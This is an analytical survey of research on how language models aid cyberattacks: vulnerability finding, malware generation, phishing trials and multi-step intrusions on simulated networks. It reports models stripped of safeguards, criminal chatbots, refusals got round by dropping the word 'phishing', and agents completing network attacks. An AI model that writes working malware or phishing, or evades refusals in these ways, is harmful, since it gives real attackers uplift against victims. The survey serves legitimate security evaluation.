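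Within days, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied that small open models could do much of the same work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE extracted the flawed FreeBSD function and asked eight models, six of them open, to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which costs 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word). AISLE also tested models on the harder OpenBSD bug and graded the answers itself. A third test used a short Java program that looks flawed but is safe.

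After publication, a reader named Chase Brower reported that gpt-oss-20b still flagged a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired code. AISLE then ran most of the models three times on both versions of the code and published the results.

| Open model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repair as safe | OpenBSD analysis | Recognized safe Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
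| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |

Three of the models called the FreeBSD function flawed in all six runs, whether or not it contained the flaw. A program that always answered "flawed" would have done the same, so their perfect record on the original function is weak evidence that they could pick it out among others. But they also explained the right flaw and how far the input could overrun its space in memory, so they did more than guess. StarCoder2 made the opposite mistake in PrimeVul's paired test, usually calling both versions safe.

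The five open models that AISLE ran three times on each version gave false alarms in 10 of their 15 verdicts on the repaired code. If a model caught every flaw but had that false-positive rate across a program in which 1% of functions were flawed, about 1.5% of its alarms would be real. The actual share would probably be higher, because most sound functions look less like a flaw than a freshly repaired one does. gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes in its six runs across the two versions, but these tested only one function, and it failed the easy Java exercise that the smaller gpt-oss-20b passed.

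Critics objected mainly that AISLE showed the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, points out that the models received the relevant code and hints about the problem. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to finding a needle among a few pieces of straw instead of in a haystack.

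Fort concedes much of this. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and says AISLE did not test them with tools or on a whole codebase. But he argues that good software around the model can narrow the search. He says Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files by how exposed they are to attack and tests suspected flaws by trying to cause a crash, as AISLE's system also does. In his view, cheap models that scan everything can find more than an expensive one that is run only on selected code.

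That is plausible for flaws that cause a crash, since a scaffold can automatically run the suspicious code and discard most false alarms. The AI Cyber Challenge systems worked this way. But AISLE's experiment didn't test it, because people chose the functions after Anthropic had announced the flaws. A critic discussing the essay on LessWrong said that AISLE's follow-up had rediscovered the FreeBSD bug with small models but not the subtler OpenBSD one. The critic also cited a test by Semgrep, the company behind the analyzer, in which even leading models failed to find the bugs without hints.

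According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a second replication, by the company Vidoc Security, used the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show what open models can do. A better test would give an open model and Mythos Preview the same complete codebases, scaffold and budget, with no hints, and count both confirmed flaws and false alarms.

All the companies involved have something to sell. AISLE's business is finding flaws with whichever model suits the task, so it benefits if customers believe the surrounding system matters more than the model, while Anthropic benefits if they believe its model is exceptional. AISLE published its transcripts, so others can check the models' answers, but the models still had the head start AISLE gave them.

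Even if Fort is right about finding flaws, his results don't undermine Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. AISLE only asked its models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD bug and never ran what they proposed. Fort himself thinks models like Mythos are ahead in the creative part of building exploits.

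## Whether malware written by uncensored models works

An exploit gets an attacker into a computer, and malware does the damage afterwards, for example by stealing files or locking them for ransom. A model asked for malware can fail the attacker in four ways. It can refuse, write code that won't compile into a program that runs, write a program that doesn't do what the attacker wanted, or write working malware that antivirus software catches. Studies differ mainly in how many of these failures they check for, and the earliest checked only whether models refused.

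### How often models agree

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) sent 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family. The requests covered ten kinds of attack technique, so only some of them asked for malware. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests, or 52% according to another part of the paper. They complied most often with ambiguous requests, such as those for help finding the machines on a network, and least often with requests to help an intruder hide.

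Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models, complied more often than Llama 2. The researchers suggest that it was better at writing the code and may have had less safety training.

Two Llama models judged whether each answer would help an attacker. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those the models had labeled helpful really were, and that the models had identified 84% of the helpful ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the 53% to about 59%. But the researchers also only read the answers, and nobody ran the code to see whether it worked.

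Later researchers built many more sets of malicious requests. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen, ranging from 100 to 12,662 requests, and concluded that refusal rates measured on them aren't comparable. One reason is that some sets mix requests to explain malware with requests to write it. In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused requests to explain malware more often than requests to write it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The same model could therefore look much safer on one set than on another.

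### Code from criminal chatbots

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether malicious code written by nine chatbots advertised on underground markets and forums would compile. The researchers took 21 requests for malicious code from the sellers' advertisements and sent each request to every chatbot three times, for 63 responses per chatbot. They then submitted the code that compiled to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs.

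They identified the model behind seven of the nine. The percentages in the table are shares of all 63 responses.

| Chatbot | Model behind it | Contained code | Compiled | Compiled and went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 78% | 67% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | 100% | 65% | 63% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | 100% | 57% | 52% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (closed) | 89% | 52% | 52% |
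| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open) | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Lin and colleagues call both OpenAI's older Davinci models and altered open models "uncensored", so a reader could easily mistake their findings for results about open models. Only FreedomGPT ran on an open model with its safeguards removed. It answered with code almost every time, but its code compiled about a third as often as DarkGPT's. Attackers in 2023 apparently had less trouble finding a model that would agree to write malware than getting code that compiled.

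Code that compiles may still be harmless. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection, half from these services and half from free chatbots on public websites. They found that 26 were malicious, while the other four did things like processing text.

Exploits fared much worse. The researchers asked the nine services to write exploits for two known flaws in a real program, and 22 of the 50 results compiled. None of them worked against that program, and many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. On a deliberately insecure training platform, 7 of 39 exploits worked. The services could reproduce a standard type of attack but couldn't adapt it to a particular target.

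### Does the program run?

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, five of them open, on 160 descriptions of malicious functions based on real malware. GPT-4 scored the resulting code on whether it included everything in the description. The researchers tested each model alone and then as an agent that could compile and revise its code.

As agents, two open models, DeepSeek Coder (79%) and Mistral-7B (75%), scored higher than GPT-4o (73%). This is partly because GPT-4o refused 18% of requests, whereas DeepSeek Coder refused 1% and Mistral-7B none. On the requests it accepted, GPT-4o scored about 89%, compared with 80% for DeepSeek Coder. The agents could see the score and comments from the grader, GPT-4, while revising, so some of their improvement may have come from learning what it scored highly. Mistral-7B had scored 46% without this help.

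In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and Amazon ran a test with stricter checks. They sent 182 requests for malicious programs to models working as agents in an empty folder. A closed model judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. Software then checked the harmful code for syntax errors, and another agent tried to run it in an isolated container. Each column in the table counts only the code that passed the earlier checks.

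| Model | Complied | Harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 78% | 78% | 75% | 42% |
| Mistral Large (open) | 77% | 74% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 51% | 49% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 74% | 70% | 61% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 33% | 32% | 31% | 19% |
| GPT-o1 (closed) | 24% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

Apart from refusals, the most common reason for failure was usually that the code didn't run. On average, the four open models produced harmful code for 68% of the requests, and about half of that code ran. About half of the two closed models' harmful code also ran, so the open models had higher totals mostly because they refused less often.

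Nobody had removed the refusals from these open models. If someone had, and the refused requests were no harder than the accepted ones, about half of all requests would have produced harmful code that ran. This is only a rough guess, because models may be more likely to refuse more ambitious requests.

"Ran" means that the program finished without an error, not that it stole or destroyed anything. The test could also miss working malware, because some malware keeps running until someone stops it, and the researchers counted only programs that finished. The drop from the share judged harmful to the share that ran varied by type of malware. It was from 64% to 27% for rootkits, which hide an intruder deep inside an operating system, but only from 61% to 56% for adware.

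The form of the task mattered even more. When Saha and colleagues asked the agents to fill a gap in an existing malicious file, the agents complied 78% of the time, but only 4% of the results ran, compared with 31% for larger projects spread over several files. In about half of the gap-filling attempts, the agent had trouble inserting its code at the right place, which is a problem with editing files rather than writing malware.

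A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with its safeguards removed wrote those larger projects. Of its 182 projects, 180 passed an automatic analysis of their structure, a separate AI service's check for malicious code and a manual review. None of these checks involved running the projects.

### Safety-stripped models and a check that the code works

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether malware does what the attacker asked. The researchers used copies of gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4 and Qwen3-Coder-30B from Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. The models had to write small add-on programs for AI agents, each of which secretly carried out one of 13 harmful behaviors, such as deleting the user's files or copying them to an attacker. For each behavior, the researchers wrote software that ran the program in a controlled environment and checked for the actual effect.

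Without this check during writing, 79% of gpt-oss-20b's programs worked, averaged over the 13 behaviors, compared with 66% for Qwen3-Coder and 56% for Phi-4. The models differed widely on harder behaviors. All three succeeded at least 93% of the time at deleting files, but their success rates at encrypting files, the core of ransomware, were 58% for gpt-oss-20b, 75% for Qwen3-Coder and 12% for Phi-4.

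When the software rejected programs that failed and the model tried again, every program the researchers kept worked, after about 2.5 attempts on average. This is partly by design, since the process discards failures, but the programs also had to pass further test cases that the models hadn't seen. The result suggests that a weak model can make up for its mistakes in a few attempts if there is a way to check whether each attempt worked. The researchers had built a check for each behavior, which a person who can't program would struggle to do.

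Removing refusals made little difference here. The original versions of the three models also reached 100%, with an average of 2.9 attempts. Four closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) also reached 100%, at a cost of one to three cents per program. Refusals may have mattered little because many of the behaviors look like ordinary programming when requested one at a time. Refusals made a much larger difference in Saha and colleagues' test, where many requests were openly malicious.

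These add-ons are also easier to write than most malware, because the victim installs them and the agent runs them with access the victim has already given it. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) covers more of an attack, describing a prototype in which a model directs a ransomware attack from exploring the victim's machine to writing the ransom note. The prototype worked under controlled conditions, even with modest open-weight models. But it could not remain on a machine, spread to others or use advanced methods of avoiding detection, all of which an attack on a company would probably need. The paper shows that such an attack is feasible but does not measure how often one would succeed.

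### What it means when antivirus software finds nothing

Most of the code in these studies got past antivirus software, but researchers disagree about what that shows. Lin and colleagues counted undetected code as a success for the attacker, while Guo and colleagues counted detection as evidence that the code was malicious. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged at most 4.4% of any open model's programs, and concluded that models were still far behind human malware authors. A low detection rate alone doesn't show which reading is right, because antivirus software should also ignore code that is broken or harmless.

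Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning programs that they already knew worked. VirusTotal flagged none of the 1,300. A combination of scanners, including some made for AI add-ons, caught about three quarters, but existing scanners also flagged many harmless add-ons. It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary malware, which antivirus companies have studied for decades. *MalGEN* (2025) used models including Google's open CodeGemma-7B to write samples with more conventional malicious behavior, and 43% to 48% of the samples got past every antivirus program. CodeGemma's samples triggered more detections on average.

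On a protected computer, security software can also monitor what a program does after it starts, so ransomware that passes a file scan might still be caught when it encrypts hundreds of files in a row.

### Compared with malware that already exists

Attackers could get malware long before language models, because source code circulates publicly and criminals sell finished programs and kits. None of these studies compared attackers who had a model with attackers who had only those sources. The studies also don't report how often new malware written by humans gets past the same scanners, so the low detection rates for the models' malware may simply reflect that the code is new.

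The closest available evidence is a price comparison. Lin and colleagues found criminal chatbots for $5 to $199, some of them charging monthly, while a worm (malware that spreads by itself) cost $399 on an underground forum. However, the worm was a finished program, whereas the chatbots' code compiled between 5% and 67% of the time.

A model could help an attacker by producing something new, by saving time, or by letting someone who can't program get malware. There is little sign that the models produced anything new. Most requests were for well-known types of malware, and Guo and colleagues based theirs on real samples. Some of the behaviors in *MalTool* are specific to AI agents, but the researchers, not the models, came up with those.

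The evidence for speed is better. Hu and colleagues produced hundreds of working programs that differed substantially from one another, with a few attempts each. This variety could help an attacker, because antivirus software that learns to recognize one version may miss the next. But nobody timed a programmer doing the same work with existing code, so we don't know how much time this saves.

Uncensored models could provide the most uplift to people who can't program, but this is also where there is the least evidence. Saha and colleagues say that an attacker needs no programming knowledge to get a running program from a single request. Their test didn't include any attackers, though, and a program that runs in a container still has to reach a victim. Errors that stop a program from running probably matter most to people who can't program, since a programmer might fix a missing file in a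 minute. Agents that test and repair their own code should narrow the gap between the two groups.

Criminal chatbots were unreliable. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, although WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in about two months. By March 2024, only four of the nine chatbots they had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models they relied on. The four that still worked included FreedomGPT, the one built on an open model, which anyone could have downloaded without paying a criminal.

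## Phishing messages and conversations

Attackers often get malware onto a computer by phishing, which means tricking someone with a deceptive message. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, for example by mentioning a project that person is working on. Phishing worked long before language models existed, so a model helps attackers only if its messages fool more people, cost less, or reach people the attacker couldn't otherwise write to.

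*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the only large field trial of open models. The models' personalized emails cost about three cents each and got nearly twice as many clicks as generic emails sent to similar people. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did more than twice as well as the models.

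### Ratings, simulations and real inboxes

Researchers test phishing in three ways. They ask people or a language model to rate the messages, they let a second model play the victim, or they send the messages to real people and count the clicks.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used commercial and open models to generate more than 18,000 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram accounts. They compared these with about 4,000 real phishing emails on eight qualities. In their user study, the generated emails were rated better on all eight and aroused less suspicion.

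The emails were never sent to the Instagram users they targeted. Each email mentioned 17 to 50 people, places, organizations and the like, most of them invented by the models. Only one or two details came from the target's own posts. Unlike a stranger rating the email, the target could tell which details are false.

### Meta's simulated victims

Wan and colleagues chose a simulation because it is fast, cheap and easy to repeat. A language model generated the victims, each with an occupation, interests, a location and a cultural background, and a model also played them. The tested model then chatted with the victim and tried to build rapport and persuade them to do something harmful, such as installing malware or revealing company secrets. Meta compared helpful-only versions of Llama 3 with GPT-4 Turbo, which is closed, and the open models Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B.

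A language model acting as judge scored 250 test cases for each model. Four people then rated the five models on the same 10 cases without knowing which model was which. They used a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), where 3 meant that the model could build some rapport and make somewhat convincing arguments. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53.

The automatic judge rated Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B close behind GPT-4 Turbo, and both significantly more successful than Meta's Llama 3 405B. So by mid-2024, one open model had nearly caught up with a leading closed model on this test.

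The judge's scores and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Wan and colleagues don't state whether they compared 50 conversations or just the averages of the five models. The true correlation is probably between 0.81 and 0.94 if they compared conversations, but it could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.99 if they compared averages.

The raters were not the targets, so even a perfect correlation would show only that they and the judge agree about which conversations look persuasive. A victim simulated by a language model reads every message and keeps replying, but in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), about half of the 9,129 university employees in the trial never opened the email. Some of those who fell for it said they had been busy and stressed. A language model is never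 busy or stressed, and it has no job or savings to lose.

A simulated victim could be easier or harder to fool than a person. Training models to be helpful may make them too cooperative, but a model might also notice a warning sign that a distracted person would miss. The scores can therefore rank the attacking models if the same things persuade simulated victims and people, but they can't predict how often people would click.

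### Two trials of closed models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

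| Email | Written by | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Spam adapted for the trial (control) | Unknown spammer, edited by the researchers | 12% |
| One email for the whole group | Human experts | 54% |
| A different email for each person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| A different email for each person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human corrections | 56% |

GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, so both models involved were closed. The researchers also tried the open model Llama 3.1, but sent none of its emails to participants. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports the same click rates.

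Claude's advantage over the control email is much too large to be chance. Its tie with the experts is less certain, because with 25 people per group the difference between two rates near 54% has a margin of error of about 28 points. The experts also wrote one email for everyone, knowing only that the recipients were students or researchers, while Claude had a profile of each person. The trial therefore can't show whether Claude would match an expert who tailored every email.

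Models seem to have improved. Czybik and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques had click rates of up to 79%.

Bethany and colleagues used a much larger sample and a better comparison of writers. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for writing three emails, then edited the professional's versions slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, topic, urgency and personalization. The university's security team sent the emails to all 9,129 employees as part of its regular phishing exercises, so nobody asked the recipients for consent. Each person received one email, which seemed to come from inside the university.

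| Topic | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 got significantly more clicks and more data only with the eclipse email. The paper also marks GPT-4's overall lead in clicks as significant, but the test statistic of 1.84 is below the 1.96 required for a standard two-sided test. Each writer produced only one email per topic, so the eclipse result could mean that GPT-4 happened to write one good email.

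The topic of a message affected clicks far more than who wrote it. A request from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as a job offer, whoever the writer was. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. Most of those 34 strongly agreed that the internal address had influenced their trust, but a language model doesn't give an attacker an account inside the organization.

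### Older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested models on older people, whom fraudsters often target. Reuters journalists helped recruit and interview the participants. The researchers first checked whether six models would write scams aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The other four, including the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four kinds of request.

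The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, one to three emails each. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's got 3 out of 83 and Claude's got 1 out of 22. DeepSeek's 40 emails and GPT's 33 got none. (These counts add up to 269 emails, not 268.) Grok, Claude and GPT are closed models. The results don't include the exact versions of the Meta and DeepSeek models that wrote the emails, although the refusal test used open ones.

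The difference between 8 of 91 for Meta's models and 0 of 40 for DeepSeek's could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.1 by Fisher's exact test), and the emails also used different pretexts. The results therefore don't show that Meta's models are the best at phishing or that DeepSeek's are the worst.

The trial also can't measure uplift, because nobody received a human-written email or an ordinary scam for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank stopped the payment.

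### Open models at a German university

Czybik and colleagues tested 7,741 employees in the phishing exercises of the Technical University of Braunschweig. They assumed an attacker who ran everything on private hardware to keep the work secret. Three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, gathered details about each person from public web pages and wrote the emails. The workflow still relied partly on a closed model, because the researchers had fine-tuned Phi-4 on examples written by GPT-4o.

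About half the employees had public information linked to their email addresses, and the open models sent personalized emails to 3,310 of them. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The others received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier exercises.

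| Email | Written by | Clicked: all recipients | Clicked: only people with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | Researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalized | Open models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic | GPT-4o (closed) | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic | Adapted template | 4.1% | 4.9% |

The percentages are shares of delivered emails, calculated from the counts in the paper. The paper's 10.0% figure for the open models is a share of emails sent.

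Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization multiplied the click rate by 2.74. But information about everyone who got a personalized email was publicly available, while most people who got a generic email had no such public information, and people without it clicked less. The figure also appears to include the researcher's handwritten emails. A fairer comparison is with the 600 randomly chosen people who had public information but got generic emails. They clicked on 5.9% of the emails that arrived, so personalization by open models multiplied the rate by about 1.8.

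Personalization increased clicks only among people with little or moderate public information about them, who clicked on 12.4% of personalized emails and 6.0% of generic ones. Among those with the most information, the rates were 6.3% and 5.5%, which is no real difference. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details, which made the emails vaguer. A more capable model might use the material better. In a small test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the open models.

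The researcher's 24.2% was based on only 99 delivered emails from one writer, so the true rate for such emails could be from about 16% to 33%. Even 16% is well above what the open models achieved. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, by contrast, Claude did as well as the experts. This doesn't prove that closed models are better at phishing, because Heiding's experts wrote only one email for a whole group.

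The absolute rates can't be compared either, because the Braunschweig employees had regular training and had been warned about phishing exercises a week earlier, while Heiding's participants had signed up to get emails.

### Cost, tailoring and language

Ordinary templates work well enough for many attackers. Few people clicked on the Braunschweig template, but if people decide independently, an attacker who sends generic emails with a 5.9% click rate to 100 employees has a better than 99% chance of at least one click. Personalized emails with a 10.4% click rate barely raise that chance. In an office of 20 people, the chance of at least one click is about 70% with generic emails and 89% with personalized ones. Personalization therefore helps most when an attacker has few targets or needs particular people to click.

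The savings are clearer, at least compared with spear phishing by hand. The researcher in Braunschweig needed 700 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. The open models got 330 clicks for roughly $100 in computing and searches, or about 30 cents per click. They got about 144 more clicks than generic emails to similar people, at roughly 70 cents per extra click. Heiding and colleagues found that a person needed 34 minutes to research and write an email as detailed as their tool's, though they timed only four. Their estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable comes from an economic model, not from measurements in the trial.

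Open models were only slightly cheaper than closed ones. An email cost about three cents in the Braunschweig experiment and about four cents with GPT-4o and Claude. For an attacker, the main advantage of an open model is that no company sees the requests, and even that may be small, because a phishing email can look just like a legitimate one. Heiding and colleagues found that most of the closed models refused to write a "phishing" email but wrote the same message when the request left out that word.

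The trials may underestimate how much AI helps attackers, because they delivered the emails past the spam filters that AI could help evade. At Bethany's university, only about 5% of phishing attempts got through the filters. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use real spam as their control, many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported the text or links, so the researchers had to rewrite it. A model can write a new version for every recipient, so filters have no repeated text to recognize. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's filter, it flagged one of 3,949. But a person can also write a fresh template, and no trial compared how long each kind of email keeps getting through.

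Defenders can also use models to filter emails. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. The open model Llama 3.1 405B had written 50 of the phishing emails. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still flag none of the 18 about one time in 20. Bethany's university delivered more than 30 million emails in 90 days, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 30,000 of them.

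There is almost no data on whether models help attackers write in languages they don't speak. Heiding and Lermen used only English requests. In Braunschweig, the open models could write in either English or German, but the researchers don't give click rates for each language. The researchers could also have read both languages themselves, so the trial doesn't show how much a model would help someone who couldn't. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people who don't speak German to write to Germans, some with a language model and others with only a translation program.

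### Conversations and phone calls

The human trials sent each person one to three separate emails and counted only clicks or entered data, so none tested a conversation. Many frauds depend on a longer exchange, such as a fake romance or a call from someone pretending to be a grandchild. Heiding and Lermen argue that models could keep up such conversations for days or weeks while slowly gaining a victim's trust, but they didn't test this. Meta's simulation tested conversations, but only with models from 2024 and without human victims.

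Experiments on phone scams have tested whether open models will write the script. *GuardPhish* (2026) sent 800 phishing requests to eight open models running offline and counted how many produced something an attacker could use directly. Mistral Small 24B produced usable text for 77.5% of the requests for phone scripts and 85.5% of those for emails, compared with 19.5% and 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attributed Llama's low rates to general caution rather than safety training aimed at phishing.

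An attacker can choose the more compliant model, so Llama's refusals protect nobody as long as Mistral's model is just as easy to download. But a phone scam needs more than a script, because the caller also has to answer unexpected questions in a believable voice without long pauses. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people took such calls from an open model.

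## Attacks of many steps on simulated networks

A successful phishing email or a stolen password usually gives an attacker control of only one ordinary machine. Researchers use cyber ranges to test whether a model can get from there to the data the attacker wants. In 2024, no open or closed model in Meta's test got far against a single Windows server. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in one of ten attempts.

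### Why a long attack is a different test

In a long attack, later steps depend on what the earlier ones produced. An agent might find a password in the first hour that becomes useful only in the fifth, on a different machine. It has to keep track of the password and recognize where it fits. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) describes two scenarios of this kind, with nine and ten subtasks. In one, the agent has to recover login details through an intermediate workstation before it can control the server that manages the network's accounts and fetch a restricted file.

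Limited memory makes this harder. A run on the UK institute's main range can use up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the scaffold therefore compacts the record as the run goes on. If the compacted version leaves out a password, the agent no longer has it.

An agent also has to recover from its errors, because a single step it can't get past may end the attack. If it eventually gets past each step with probability *p*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 32 steps, an agent finishes 19% of the time if *p* is 95% and 72% of the time if *p* is 99%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore make a model that rarely finishes an attack finish most of the time.

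### Meta's test on one Windows server

The agent study in Meta's CyberSecEval 3 tested open and closed models on the same target. Only 43 of its 85 runs tested Llama 3, according to the appendix, although the main text reads as if all of them did. Wan and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B 20 times, Llama 3 405B 23 times, the closed GPT-4 Turbo 22 times and Alibaba's open Qwen2 72B 20 times. Each run lasted 100 turns and had its own isolated copy of the target.

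The target was close to a freshly installed Windows server, with a few changes that made a break-in possible. One account had an easily guessed password. The researchers also provided five supposedly leaked logins, one of which was real, so the agent could have got in without an exploit.

The researchers compared the transcripts with a list of 37 actions taken from reports on real ransomware groups, each rated as low, medium or high risk. All four models could scan the network, but none of their exploits worked. Llama 3.1 70B completed over half of the low-risk actions. Every model completed at least one medium-risk action in at least one run, and Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo completed several. No model completed a high-risk action or showed any ability to keep its access to the machine.

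GPT-4 Turbo did not clearly beat the open models, but no model passed the test, so the result doesn't show that they were equally capable. Some of the failures are also weak evidence of inability, because the range had only one target, which left an agent no second machine to spread to, and at least one of the listed actions normally requires a server that manages accounts for a whole network.

Wan and colleagues concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with agents based on Llama 3. That was reasonable for the simple agent they tested, but they had tried only three similar sets of instructions and no planning techniques. They note that Google's scaffold had raised scores on an earlier Meta test by up to 20 times. The grading was also uncertain. In the results section, they describe using a consensus of three language models as judges, but in the discussion of future work, they refer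 to a single judge that sometimes credited actions that had not succeeded.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a much larger range called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four separate parts of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

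TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the steps as largely sequential checkpoints. The early ones involve exploring the network and attacking a website. Later ones include stealing login details, moving between machines, reverse engineering a program and compromising the system that builds the company's software. The later checkpoints take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so an agent at step 16 has done less than half the work.

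| Model | Access | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | Open | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Not given | 6 |
| Leading US closed models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

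AISI published the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol performed best in the later tests, followed by Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges.

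The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models looks smaller in the average number of steps completed than in the completion rates. If an agent had the same chance *p* of getting past each of the 32 steps, and a run ended at the first step it couldn't get past, it would complete *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*) steps on average. To match the averages in the table, *p* would have to be about 92% for GLM-5.2, 96% for K3 and 99% for the leading closed models.

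K3 would finish about one run in four at 96%, and the closed models would finish about eight in ten. Both did somewhat worse, perhaps because the later steps are harder, as TechInformed describes them, or perhaps by chance, since ten runs are few. K3's one success in ten is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the difference between one run in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

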